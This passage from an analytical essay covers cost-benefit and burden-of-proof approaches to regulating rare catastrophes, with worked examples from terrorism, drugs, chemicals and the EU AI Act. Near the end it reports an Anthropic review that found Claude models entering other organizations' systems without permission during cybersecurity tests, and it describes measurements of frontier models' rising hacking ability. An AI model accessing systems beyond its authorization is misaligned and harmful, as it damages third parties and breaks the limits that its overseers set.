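20 × $13 million = $260 million a year.

Suppose an agency wants developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, to run tests and install safeguards against losing control of them. The agency has no annual count of such disasters, so it has no base rate (how often something has happened in the past) from which to calculate a probability in the usual way. Without a probability to multiply by the size of the loss, it lists the benefits as "not quantified".

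Costs are easier to estimate, because the agency can ask developers how many engineers the tests would occupy and how much the computing time would cost. If the total is $1 billion a year, the summary shows an annual cost of $1 billion and no monetized benefit. A hurried reader could easily take this to mean that the danger is zero, though nobody has decided that.

Cost estimates have gaps too. If a required test delays a useful medical AI by six months, the resulting harm may not appear on any invoice, and an agency may find it as hard to put a dollar value on as the disaster the test is meant to prevent. Companies can also exaggerate costs or find cheaper ways to comply. But an agency can nearly always produce a cost figure, even if it's a poor one, because the rule itself causes the spending.

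### Break-even analysis

In a break-even analysis, the agency calculates how likely the harm would have to be for the rule's benefits to equal its costs, rather than estimating how likely the harm is.

Let C be the rule's yearly cost, L the loss if the harm occurs, and p the chance that it occurs in a given year without the rule. Let e be the share of the expected loss that the rule prevents. The expected benefit each year is p × e × L, so the rule pays when

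p × e × L > C, or p > C ÷ (e × L).

Take a rule that costs $1 billion a year and halves the expected loss from a $500 billion disaster. The break-even chance is

$1 billion ÷ (0.5 × $500 billion) = 0.004,

or 0.4 percent a year, which is one disaster every 250 years on average.

If the agency's best estimate of the annual chance of disaster is 0.5 percent, the expected benefit is $1.25 billion a year and the rule passes by $250 million. If a reviewer puts the chance at zero because there are no documented cases, the expected benefit is zero and the rule fails by $1 billion. Yet a short record gives little basis for choosing between the two estimates. Even at 0.5 percent a year, the chance of ten years without a disaster is about 95 percent.

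In *Ethyl*, Judge Wright did not specify how large the product of probability and harm had to be before EPA could act. Break-even analysis sets that threshold at C ÷ e, the cost of the rule divided by its effectiveness.

The answer is only as reliable as the other inputs. The table shows the break-even chance for the same $1 billion rule under different assumptions.

| Loss if the harm occurs | Rule prevents half the expected loss | Rule prevents a tenth |
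|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 4% a year | 20% a year |
| $500 billion | 0.4% | 2% |
| $5 trillion | 0.04% | 0.2% |

A rule's effectiveness, e, deserves as much attention as the probability of harm, though it usually gets less. Nobody has observed how well a rule prevents a disaster that has never occurred, so e is also a judgment. An ineffective rule against a terrible danger can have a lower net benefit than an effective rule against a modest one.

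### The passport rule

The Department of Homeland Security has often used break-even analysis for terrorism rules because past attacks are too few and varied to give a reliable rate. One such rule, issued in 2008, required Americans returning by land from Canada or Mexico to show a passport or a similarly secure document. Until then, border officers could accept a driver's license and birth certificate, or just a traveler's word.

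In *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Willis and LaTourrette (2008) analyzed the rule for land crossings. They took the expected yearly loss from terrorism from a model Risk Management Solutions had built for insurers. Their central estimates ranged from $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion, depending on the value they gave to deaths and injuries. They then solved for effectiveness instead of probability, and found that the rule's benefits would cover its cost if it cut the national loss from terrorism by 7 to 13 percent. That implies a cost of roughly $350 million a year.

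Halving the estimated risk doubled the required reduction to between 14 and 26 percent, and doubling the estimate cut it to between 3.5 and 6.6 percent. The model's attack probabilities depended heavily on expert judgment.

The calculation could not show whether passport checks could plausibly prevent a tenth of all terrorism losses in the United States, so somebody still had to judge that. The case of Ahmed Ressam gave reason to doubt it. Customs officers caught him in 1999 bringing explosives from Canada to bomb Los Angeles airport, and he was carrying a Canadian passport in a false name.

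The method can also count against security spending. In *Terror, Security, and Money*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) applied it to the increase in American homeland security spending since 2001, roughly $75 billion a year. They calculated that to break even, the increase would have to stop 1,667 attacks a year like the attempted Times Square car bombing of 2010, or more than four a day. Few people would find that plausible, so the calculation was almost enough on its own to show that the increase wasn't justified.

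A break-even threshold is much less decisive when it falls within the range of credible estimates. Suppose experts in the AI example estimate the yearly chance of harm at anywhere from 0.01 percent to 5 percent. The expected benefit then ranges from $25 million to $12.5 billion, against a cost of $1 billion. The outcome can even depend on how the agency combines the estimates. If nine out of ten experts say zero and the tenth says 5 percent, the rule passes if the agency uses the average (0.5 percent) but fails if it uses the median (zero).

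Sunstein, who ran the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) from 2009 to 2012, defends break-even analysis in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) as a discipline for agencies that lack full information. He accepts that it works best when an agency can put upper or lower bounds on the missing benefit, or compare it with something that has a known value. For a terrorist attack, an agency can use the cost of earlier attacks as a guide to the size of the loss (L). Agencies have less to go on when a harm has no close precedent, although analysts can often estimate the damage from a given failure more easily than its probability.

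### Unpriced benefits in court

White House review is a matter between the President and the agencies, but a statute can also make cost a legal issue. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court considered limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants from power plants. The Clean Air Act required EPA to regulate the plants if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". EPA made that finding without considering cost and weighed cost only later, when it set the limits.

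EPA had estimated that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year. It could put a dollar value on only $4 million to $6 million a year in benefits from reducing the toxic pollutants themselves, mainly from preventing IQ loss in children whose mothers ate contaminated freshwater fish during pregnancy. It listed other benefits from cutting these pollutants but could not price them. The equipment used to control them would also remove soot and sulfur dioxide, which brought the total estimated benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion a year.

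The Court ruled against EPA five to four. Justice Scalia wrote that it was not rational, let alone "appropriate", to impose "billions of dollars in economic costs in return for a few dollars" of benefits. But he declined to require a formal analysis that assigned a monetary value to every advantage and disadvantage. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, agreed that EPA could not ignore costs but argued that it had considered them at the right stage.

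An agency can therefore satisfy *Michigan* with a qualitative argument, if its statute allows one. But unquantified benefits leave an administration more room to reach the answer it prefers, whether for or against regulation. In 2020, under Trump, EPA compared the cost with the few million dollars of monetized benefits, gave the rest little weight, and withdrew its finding that regulation was appropriate. In 2023, under Biden, it gave the unmonetized benefits more weight and restored the finding.

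In *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty*, Masur and Posner (2016) argue that agencies should give their best guess of the value of benefits they would otherwise leave unquantified. An agency that approves a rule that costs $1 billion because of its unquantified benefits has already judged that those benefits are worth at least $1 billion. They say the agency should state its estimate openly, explain it, and revise it as evidence comes in. Others could then challenge the estimate, and the agency could learn from its mistakes.

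Masur and Posner's proposal would help with the AI rule, because "0.5 percent, based on the following evidence" gives a reviewer much more to evaluate than "not quantified". But readers may mistake a guess for a measurement, which was part of the Consumer Product Safety Commission's problem in *Gulf South*. An agency that followed their advice would be wise to publish a range and say that it came from judgment.

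### Losses without limit

Some economists doubt that multiplying a probability by a loss makes sense for the worst disasters. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that the most extreme outcomes can dominate the calculation, however unlikely they are.

His argument depends on how quickly probabilities fall as losses grow. Suppose each step up in severity multiplies the loss by ten. If each step also makes the event a hundred times less likely, it adds only a tenth as much to the expected loss as the step before, and the total approaches a finite value. If each step makes the event only five times less likely, it adds twice as much as the step before, and the total grows without limit. Statisticians call the second distribution fat-tailed.

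Weitzman gave two reasons to expect something like the second case. First, people have seen too few extreme events to know how the tail behaves, so they cannot rule out outcomes far outside the record. Second, losses hurt more as people grow poorer, so losing the last part of a society's income does far more harm than losing the first. Under his assumptions, there is no upper bound on how much people should sacrifice today to avoid catastrophe, a result he called the "dismal theorem". A short record normally weakens the case for a rule because the agency cannot estimate the benefit, but in Weitzman's model it is part of the reason the expected loss is so large.

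In the break-even formula, the required probability falls towards zero as L grows. Suppose L is the death of everyone in the United States, 340 million people valued at $13 million each. The benefits of the $1 billion rule that halves the risk would then exceed its cost if the yearly chance were above about one in 2.2 million. An agency is unlikely to have evidence that could show whether the real chance was above or below that.

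Nordhaus (2011) replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that the theorem holds only under restrictive conditions. The tail must be very fat, and people must be so averse to risk that they would pay an unlimited amount to remove a tiny chance of losing everything. Nobody treats the risk of an asteroid strike that way. Society must also be unable to learn about the danger and respond in time. Weitzman accepted that putting a finite value on survival makes the result finite, though the result then depends heavily on the value chosen.

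Nordhaus is right that an infinite expected loss cannot guide policy. Analysts could assign one to many remote dangers, and a government cannot spend everything it has on each. Opponents of a rule could also imagine a catastrophe that the rule might cause, such as a rival country gaining a decisive military lead. But Weitzman's weaker point still holds. If the worst outcomes contribute much of the expected loss, an analysis that omits them because nobody can estimate them well will understate that loss, perhaps badly. Nordhaus's last condition also matters more for some harms than for others, since a harm that arrives all at once gives people little chance to learn and respond.

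### Writing the review into law

Several proposals in Congress would require parts of this review by law. The *Regulatory Accountability Act* (2025), which Representative Beth Van Duyne of Texas introduced in the House, would amend the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on rulemaking. It would define a major rule as one that OIRA's head expects to have an annual effect of $100 million or more, raise prices substantially, significantly harm areas such as innovation, or raise novel legal issues.

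For each major rule, the agency would have to compare the costs and benefits of a reasonable number of alternatives; under the bill, three would presumptively be enough. The agency would explain in its proposal how the benefits "justify" the costs and why it rejected the alternatives. It would also publish a notice at least 90 days before the proposal and then allow at least 90 days for comments. OIRA would review the proposal before publication, as it does now.

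The bill calls for qualitative as well as quantitative analysis, so an agency could still rely on benefits without assigning them a monetary value. The agency would also have to base the rule on the "best publicly available" information. That could be a problem for AI rules, since much of the evidence about the most capable models comes from tests that companies keep confidential.

The larger change would be that courts could review the agency's analysis. An agency that neglects Clinton's order answers only to the President, but courts can generally enforce duties in the Administrative Procedure Act. A company could argue in court that an agency had overlooked a cheaper alternative or had failed to explain why an unpriced benefit was worth the cost. Requiring three alternatives is much milder than what the Fifth Circuit demanded in the asbestos case, but the requirement would apply to major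 rules on every subject, and some judges might read it strictly.

### Which AI measures face the review

The White House would review a federal agency's rule requiring AI developers to test their models, report accidents or secure their systems against theft. Clinton's order exempts rules on military and foreign affairs, but not those on exports of civilian goods, so a rule on sales of AI chips abroad would not automatically be exempt. Significant guidance documents that impose costs also count under the ten-for-one order.

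An agency writing a rule against using AI to make biological weapons, for example, might seek the ten-for-one order's exemption for national and homeland security. OMB first requires a cost-benefit analysis showing that better security is the rule's primary direct benefit. In most cases the rule must also be urgent enough, or otherwise suitable, to skip the usual public comments. An agency might struggle to show urgency if the misuse has not yet occurred. The exemption for emergencies usually only gives an agency more time to find ten rules to repeal.

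OIRA has no power over statutes passed by Congress or state legislatures. Legislators may commission a cost-benefit analysis, but they can vote for an AI law without one. Since 2024, most of the American debate over AI safety has been about federal and state bills, which the White House may oppose but cannot return for better analysis.

The review applies again if a federal statute leaves the details to an agency. Suppose Congress required developers to test their models for dangerous abilities and told the Commerce Department to choose the tests. OIRA would review the department's rule. Under OMB's guidance, the department would measure costs against a world without the statute, so the cost of the testing Congress ordered would count towards the department's cap. If Congress had set a deadline, the department could issue the rule on time, but it would generally still have to find the offsetting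 repeals afterwards.

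## Laws that make the seller prove safety

Asbestos, benzene and leaded gasoline stayed on sale while American agencies assembled evidence against them. Under premarket approval, by contrast, nobody may sell a product until its maker shows that it meets a safety standard. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies this system to new drugs, but for dietary supplements, such as vitamins and herbs, Congress put the burden of proof on the government. Companies have sold the stimulant ephedrine under both sets of rules, so its history shows how much the burden of proof matters when the agency and the chemical stay the same.

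### One stimulant under two laws

Congress first required drug makers to show safety before sale in 1938, after a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans. If FDA did not reject an application within sixty days, the drug was approved automatically. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly abroad, Congress ended automatic approval and required evidence that a drug works (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*).

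The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section requires full reports of the investigations into a drug's safety. FDA can refuse a drug if those investigations reveal a danger. Federal regulations in the eCFR also let FDA keep a drug off the market if the results "do not show that the drug product is safe" or if there is too little information to tell.

A dietary supplement usually stays on the market when its safety is in doubt. The U.S. *Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994* treats supplements as food, which needs no approval, and opens with a finding that safety problems with them are "relatively rare". FDA can remove a supplement that presents a "significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury" when people use it as the label directs, but the government bears the burden of proof "on each element".

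| | New drug | Dietary supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | The maker must submit tests and win approval | No approval; most ingredients new since October 1994 need 75 days' notice and some evidence of safety |
| If nobody has tested it | FDA can refuse it | It stays on sale, unless the ingredient is new |
| To remove it later | FDA must find that evidence no longer shows it to be safe | FDA must prove a significant or unreasonable risk |
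| Injury reports in the 1990s | The maker had to send them to FDA | The maker could keep them |

### Eleven years of ephedra

The plant ephedra contains ephedrine and several related stimulants, which raise blood pressure and heart rate. U.S. law treated pills of ground ephedra sold for weight loss as supplements, even though it treated pills of synthetic ephedrine as drugs. By 2003 the industry estimated that Americans were taking as many as 3 billion servings of ephedra a year.

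FDA could act quickly against synthetic ephedrine. In 2001 it seized $2.8 million worth of pills because they contained the synthetic ingredient but were labeled as supplements. It also banned certain nonprescription drugs that combined ephedrine with another stimulant. But Metabolife 356, a popular diet supplement, could still contain both ephedra and caffeine, as Crosse (2003) told Congress in *Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedra*, testimony for the General Accounting Office (GAO).

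The injury reports in Crosse's count go back to February 1993. By 1997 FDA had several hundred, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Dietary Supplements* (2004). That June, the agency proposed to keep each serving below 8 milligrams of ephedrine and related stimulants, forbid mixtures with other stimulants, and require a label with instructions to stop after seven days. GAO reviewed the proposal in 1999 and agreed that the supplements could cause serious harm, but it criticized FDA for basing the dose and duration limits on injury reports. FDA withdrew those limits in April 2000.

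The reports were weak evidence, and there were far too few of them. Few contained enough medical detail to establish a cause, and with billions of servings a year, some users would have had heart attacks anyway. A study FDA commissioned estimated that the agency heard of less than 1 percent of injuries from supplements. In February 1999 Metabolife told FDA that no customer had ever notified it of a serious health problem, though the company had already received at least 138 reports of significant ones, including heart attacks and strokes.

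GAO eventually reviewed the company's records of customer calls and found 14,684 that described at least one health problem. These included 92 heart attacks, strokes, seizures and deaths. More than a third of these serious cases involved people who said they were under 30, and most of the callers who described how they had used the product had followed the label. FDA had received only 2,277 reports about all ephedra supplements, still 15 times as many as for the next most reported herb.

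In February 2003 Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old pitcher for the Baltimore Orioles, died of heatstroke after taking ephedra. The same month, the research group RAND published a review commissioned by the National Institutes of Health. It identified 21 cases in which a person had taken ephedra or ephedrine shortly before a serious event and doctors had ruled out other causes with reasonable certainty. RAND also found a slight benefit, which was some short-term weight loss.

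The FDA's *Final Rule Declaring Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedrine Alkaloids Adulterated* (2004) banned the supplements from April 2004, eleven years after the first reports in Crosse's count. The agency said it did not need to prove "actual harm to specific individuals", only that scientific evidence supported the existence of a risk. It relied on the combined evidence from the stimulants' known effects, published studies and the injury reports. It reasoned that even a fairly small risk of a stroke was unreasonable because the benefits were so small.

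The 1994 law therefore does not require documented harm, but in practice it came close to doing so. Companies did not have to run trials, so few good ones existed. By the time FDA wanted better data, it had so many reports of deaths and injuries that it considered sponsoring a trial unethical. Much of its evidence had to come from people who had bought ephedra and fallen ill. A company that wanted to sell ephedra as a diet drug would have had to run those trials first.

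The burden of proof explains only part of the delay. FDA had to reopen the comment period in 1997 because it had left documents out of the record, and much of the pharmacology it relied on in 2004 was already well known. The agency could probably have made a similar argument several years earlier, although its retreat in 2000 suggests it did not expect to win.

### The appeal over low doses

Nutraceutical Corporation, which sold ephedra with a recommended dose of 10 milligrams a day or less, sued, arguing that FDA had no trials showing harm at such low doses. A federal trial judge agreed in 2005. According to the Department of Justice's brief in the case, *Nutraceutical Corp. v. von Eschenbach*, the judge held that weighing risks against benefits improperly made companies prove that their products did some good, and that FDA could not meet its burden by saying that nobody could identify a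 safe dose.

The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in August 2006. It held that the word "unreasonable" requires comparing risks with benefits, and that FDA had kept the burden of proof because the agency itself had gathered the evidence on both.

For the low doses, the court relied on a calculation FDA had commissioned from Mario Inchiosa. He started with a study in which small infusions of epinephrine (adrenaline) raised people's heart rate and blood pressure. Ephedrine acts similarly but less powerfully, so he adjusted for the difference, added generous margins of error, and concluded that 9 milligrams a day might be dangerous. The court decided, based on the evidence, that any dose more likely than not posed an unreasonable risk.

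This approach is more forgiving than the Fifth Circuit's in *Gulf South*, where the court rejected a cancer estimate based on rats. But FDA had an easier task than the Consumer Product Safety Commission. It did not have to say how many people would have strokes, because almost any appreciable risk would outweigh a benefit the agency considered trivial. The U.S. Supreme Court left the ruling in place with a one-line order in *Nutraceutical Corp. v. Von Eschenbach* (2007).

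The Department of Justice told the justices that this was the first time FDA had banned a dietary supplement. In December 2006, Congress passed a law requiring supplement makers to report serious injuries to FDA, but makers still do not have to test most products before selling them.

### Drugs that arrive late or never

Premarket approval can also cause deaths, and these are harder to document. If a patient dies while a good drug is still under review, the death certificate lists the disease as the cause and does not mention the delay.

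The best-known estimate of this cost comes from the economist Sam Peltzman, who used trends in the drug market before 1962 to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without that year's amendments. He predicted 41 a year, but the actual number was 16, as Mulligan (2021) recounts in *Peltzman Revisited*. Congress had intended the amendments to keep out useless drugs, but Peltzman found that drugs doctors rated ineffective were a small share of the market both before and after the change. He estimated that consumers' net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

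Grabowski and colleagues objected that Peltzman had attributed the entire decline to regulation. Companies might have exhausted the easier discoveries of the 1950s. Thalidomide had made doctors and manufacturers more cautious, and advances in toxicology would have led to more testing even if the law had not required it.

To separate these causes, they compared the United States with Britain, where regulation was looser in the 1960s but the science was the same. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. They attributed the whole British decline to causes other than regulation and still found that the amendments had multiplied the cost of developing each new American drug by 2.3. Using a second method, based on how long the FDA took to approve drugs, they estimated a multiple of 1.86.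 The British data covered only two years before the amendments, so neither number is exact, but the comparison is good evidence that the law made new drugs much more expensive to develop.

Patients in other countries also got many drugs before Americans did. *Safety Efficacy New Drug Approval*, an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, describes a "drug lag" of months or years by the late 1960s. In 1992 Congress let FDA charge manufacturers fees and use the money to review drugs faster. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* estimates that the change gave patients the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 more years of life. It also estimates that patients lost at most about 56,000 years of life to drugs that FDA later withdrew as unsafe.

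Others found signs that the hurry made approvals less safe. Daniel Carpenter of Harvard led a study of 313 drugs approved from 1993 to 2004, which KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* summarizes. Of the 97 drugs that FDA approved within two months of its deadline, 14 percent later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of the rest. FDA answered that it did not approve drugs before it was ready. The researchers rechecked their statistics and stood by them, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. However, those percentages amount to only about twenty drugs, and drugs that take until the deadline may be harder to evaluate.

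Today Americans often get new drugs before Europeans do. *Comparison Of Approval Dates Of New Substances* (Batscheider, Shlaen and colleagues, 2025) looked at medicines that both FDA and the European Medicines Agency had approved since 2018. FDA approved 57 percent of them more than six months before the European agency did, and the European agency was more than six months ahead on 11 percent. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* found an average gap of only about a month from 2013 to 2023, but it compared calendar years and included a few drugs with gaps of around a decade in each direction. The median review for cancer drugs from 2010 to 2019 took 200 days at FDA and 426 in Europe, according to *Cancer Therapy Approval Timings, Review Speed, and Publication of Pivotal Registration Trials*.

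Both systems require proof before sale, so much of the delay must come from procedure and staffing. A legislature can also lower the standard temporarily. In a declared emergency, FDA may authorize a product that it reasonably believes "may be effective" if the known and potential benefits outweigh the risks. FDA authorized the first Covid-19 vaccines under this standard in December 2020, and Mulligan considers the net benefits of speeding up those vaccines unprecedented.

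### The precautionary principle in Europe

Under the precautionary principle in European law, lack of full scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to postpone protective measures. Governments endorsed a version of it at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, limited to cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The European Union's treaties make the principle a basis of environmental policy, and EU courts also apply it to public health. It permits early action but does not always require the seller to prove safety.

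A case about pig and poultry feed established how much evidence the EU needs to restrict a product before harm is proven. Farmers used small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to make animals grow faster. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people, which would make related human medicines useless. Nobody had proved that this had happened, and the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that the evidence did not justify a ban. The EU's member governments banned the drug as a growth promoter anyway in December 1998, and Pfizer, its only producer, sued.

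The EU's Court of First Instance rejected all of the company's claims on September 11, 2002 (UNEP 2002). Governments did not have to wait for the harm to occur. *Precautionary Principle*, a review of the court's rulings, quotes the court as saying that a risk assessment need not supply "conclusive scientific evidence" that the risk is real or that its effects would be serious. But a measure cannot rest on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", meaning scientifically unverified conjecture. Officials must first assess how probable the harm is and how bad it would be. They may overrule their scientific advisers, but only with reasons of comparable scientific quality.

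Judge Wald had set almost the same limits in the American case on chemical testing. To justify a test, EPA needed evidence that went beyond speculation but could fall short of a 50 percent probability. The European court accepted a similar amount of evidence for a ban, though the ban covered only one use of the drug and still let veterinarians treat sick animals.

### Provisional measures in trade law

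World Trade Organization (WTO) rules limit how long a government can regulate on incomplete evidence. The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, in force since 1995, generally requires governments to base measures in these areas on a scientific risk assessment. Article 5.7 makes an exception where "relevant scientific evidence is insufficient". A government may then act provisionally on the information it has, but it must seek the missing evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

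Japan lost two cases over these conditions. It required separate quarantine tests for each variety of imported fruit, such as apples and cherries. In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that Japan had not looked for evidence that the varieties differed in any way that mattered, and had not reviewed the rule in time. In 2003 it ruled against restrictions that Japan had placed on American apples to keep out fire blight, a plant disease. Scientists had about two hundred years of experience with the disease, so the evidence was sufficient, even if Japan found some of it uncertain.

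A measure under Article 5.7 is therefore available only while there is too little evidence for a proper risk assessment, whereas most rules become easier to defend as evidence accumulates. Article 5.7 would suit a new danger that scientists can study within a few years better than a rare catastrophe, for which a government might review the measure every few years and still have nothing new to report.

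### No data, no market

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, took effect in 2007. Any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year generally has to register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply safety data. The data requirements increase with the quantity. A company that does not register a chemical may not sell it, a rule known as "no data, no market". The rule covers both new chemicals and those already on the market when REACH took effect, which had registration deadlines from 2010 to 2018.

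By the last deadline, companies had registered about 21,500 substances in Europe. In its first three decades under the Toxic Substances Control Act, EPA had ordered tests on fewer than 200. Much of the information companies filed in Europe came from existing data or comparisons with similar chemicals rather than new tests, but European regulators could now require information about a chemical without first suspecting it was harmful.

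The agency issued registration numbers after checking that files were complete, but a complete file could still contain inadequate studies. In 2018 Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reported that about a third of the files it had examined on the highest-volume chemicals failed to meet the legal requirements. The chemicals stayed on sale in the meantime. The EU later raised the share of files that the agency must check in depth from 5 percent to 20 percent.

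REACH also shifts less of the burden of proof to sellers than its slogan suggests. To restrict a registered chemical, authorities still have to show an unacceptable risk. Sellers bear the burden only for chemicals on a list of the most dangerous, which need permission for each use. In 2019 an EU court annulled permission for certain lead pigments because the European Commission, the EU's executive, had granted it while uncertain whether safer alternatives existed. The court held that such doubts must count against the applicant.

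### The EU's rules for the largest AI models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk from the most advanced capabilities that could spread widely and has "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act's preamble mentions help with making weapons and problems of human control, so the Act covers novel misuse and loss of control even if neither has happened.

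The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception, but must supply the evidence. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, for example after a panel of independent scientists reports reason to suspect a concrete risk.

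The developer of a model in this class must test it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behavior, and must assess and reduce the risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

Developers can release a model without prior approval, but the Commission can demand information and run its own evaluation. If that evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can require further safeguards. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn where necessary. The Act thus requires almost no evidence of danger before developers must test a model and considerably more before the Commission can order changes, much as American chemical law does. The trigger for testing is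 easier to apply than the "may present" standard was for EPA, since a developer knows roughly how much computing it has used. However, computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and better training methods can produce a more capable model that falls below the threshold.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, but not these duties.

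### What a developer cannot prove

Nobody can test a product enough to show that it carries no risk. If *n* people take a drug in a trial and none of them suffers a particular injury, statisticians can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below

3 ÷ *n*.

A drug that kills almost one patient in a thousand could still cause no deaths in a trial of 3,000 people. To rule out a death rate of one in a million, a company would need three million volunteers.

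FDA can decide with much less evidence because Congress defined what counts as enough. A company must run adequate and well-controlled trials, and FDA weighs the risks found in them against the benefits. Trial patients broadly resemble the patients who later take the drug, and if the drug proves dangerous, the company can stop the trial while most of the public is unharmed. FDA can also withdraw the drug later if rarer injuries appear.

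The developer of a frontier model can report that testers tried and failed to provoke dangerous behavior, but it cannot measure the chance of losing control of the model by running a thousand independent releases and counting the disasters. The developer usually knows more about the model than a regulator does, which is a good reason to make it do the testing and disclose the results. But the evidence needed to estimate the chance of losing control may not exist. Requiring proof that no catastrophe would occur would keep harmless models off the market along with dangerous ones, and accepting the developer's own assurance would probably stop neither. Legislators who move the burden of proof to the developer therefore still have to decide which tests and safeguards are enough, and who will judge them.

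## What can be known about a harm that has not yet occurred

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, as opponents of an AI bill can point out. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, for the same reason that a drug trial without deaths does not show that the drug never kills.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a disaster has the same chance, p, of happening in any year, and that one year does not affect the next. The chance of getting through n years without a disaster is

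(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the highest p that fits a clean record reasonably well, statisticians set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so when p is small the answer is close to

3 ÷ n.

When an event has not occurred in n trials, the rule of three puts the 95 percent upper limit on its probability at about 3/n. The rule applies to years without a disaster just as it does to drug trial patients without an injury, so showing that a disaster's yearly chance is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 years without one.

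By November 2026, ChatGPT had been public for four years. Four years without a catastrophe rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only a yearly chance of catastrophe above 53 percent.

The 53 percent figure is only an upper limit, so it doesn't imply that the yearly chance is anywhere near that high. But the record does little to settle a disagreement about smaller numbers. Four years without the harm have a 99.6 percent probability if the yearly chance is 0.1 percent, and an 81 percent probability if it is 5 percent. Someone who initially thought these two yearly chances equally likely should now favor the lower one by only about 55 to 45.

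Counting conversations instead of years does not help. After a billion conversations without a catastrophe, the upper limit on the risk is three in a billion per conversation. If people hold another billion conversations next year, that limit still allows for three catastrophes.

The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed the event. If a search catches only a third of events, the upper limit triples. Noticing is safe to assume for a catastrophe but not for smaller failures, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates. In July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organizations' systems without permission. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. It then searched about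 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no others as serious. The larger search is much better evidence that there were no other cases this serious, although it relied on Claude to judge Claude models' conduct.

### Why AI models are not comparable trials

The rule of three works for repeated trials of the same thing, such as flights of one type of aircraft. AI developers replace their models every few months with more capable ones, so a year of safe use is evidence about systems that many customers have stopped using.

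The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured how fast their hacking abilities are improving. Before April 2025, no model could complete its expert-level hacking tasks. According to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview now succeeds at 73 percent of them. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

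AISI then built a much harder network called Zero Energy. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break into it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's next two top models succeeded in every run they completed. Applying the rule of three to Sol's failures would have given false reassurance about the Astra models, however many times Sol had failed.

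Even forecasts that allow for progress can go out of date quickly. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the first rate, the length would grow almost threefold in a year, and at the second, nearly sixfold. Newer models have since exceeded even the faster projection.

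The record of earlier models can also make a new model look more dangerous than it is. Developers fix faults and strengthen safeguards, so an accident that happened with last year's model may be impossible with this year's.

### Counts, fault trees and neither

A lack of documented cases matters more for some harms than for others. Chatbots give bad medical advice and criminals use them to write scams, both often enough that an agency can collect cases, calculate a rate and see whether a rule lowers it. People get hurt while the agency waits for evidence, but the evidence does arrive, and no single case is a disaster for society as a whole.

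Reactor meltdowns are too rare for this, but engineers know how reactors fail. They use a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose a reactor melts down if it loses outside electricity and both of its backup generators fail to start. If it loses outside power once every ten years, and each generator fails one time in fifty, the yearly chance of a meltdown is

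0.1 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00004,

or one in 25,000. Engineers can make this estimate without ever seeing a meltdown, because power cuts and generator failures are common enough to count.

The calculation is only right if the generators fail independently. If flooding disables both of them in one in 200 power cuts, the yearly chance of losing both to flooding during a power cut is 0.1 × 0.005, or one in 2,000. In 2011 a tsunami flooded backup generators at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The first large American study to use fault trees, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Three years later, a review panel could not tell whether that figure was too high or too low, but was certain the study had understated the uncertainty.

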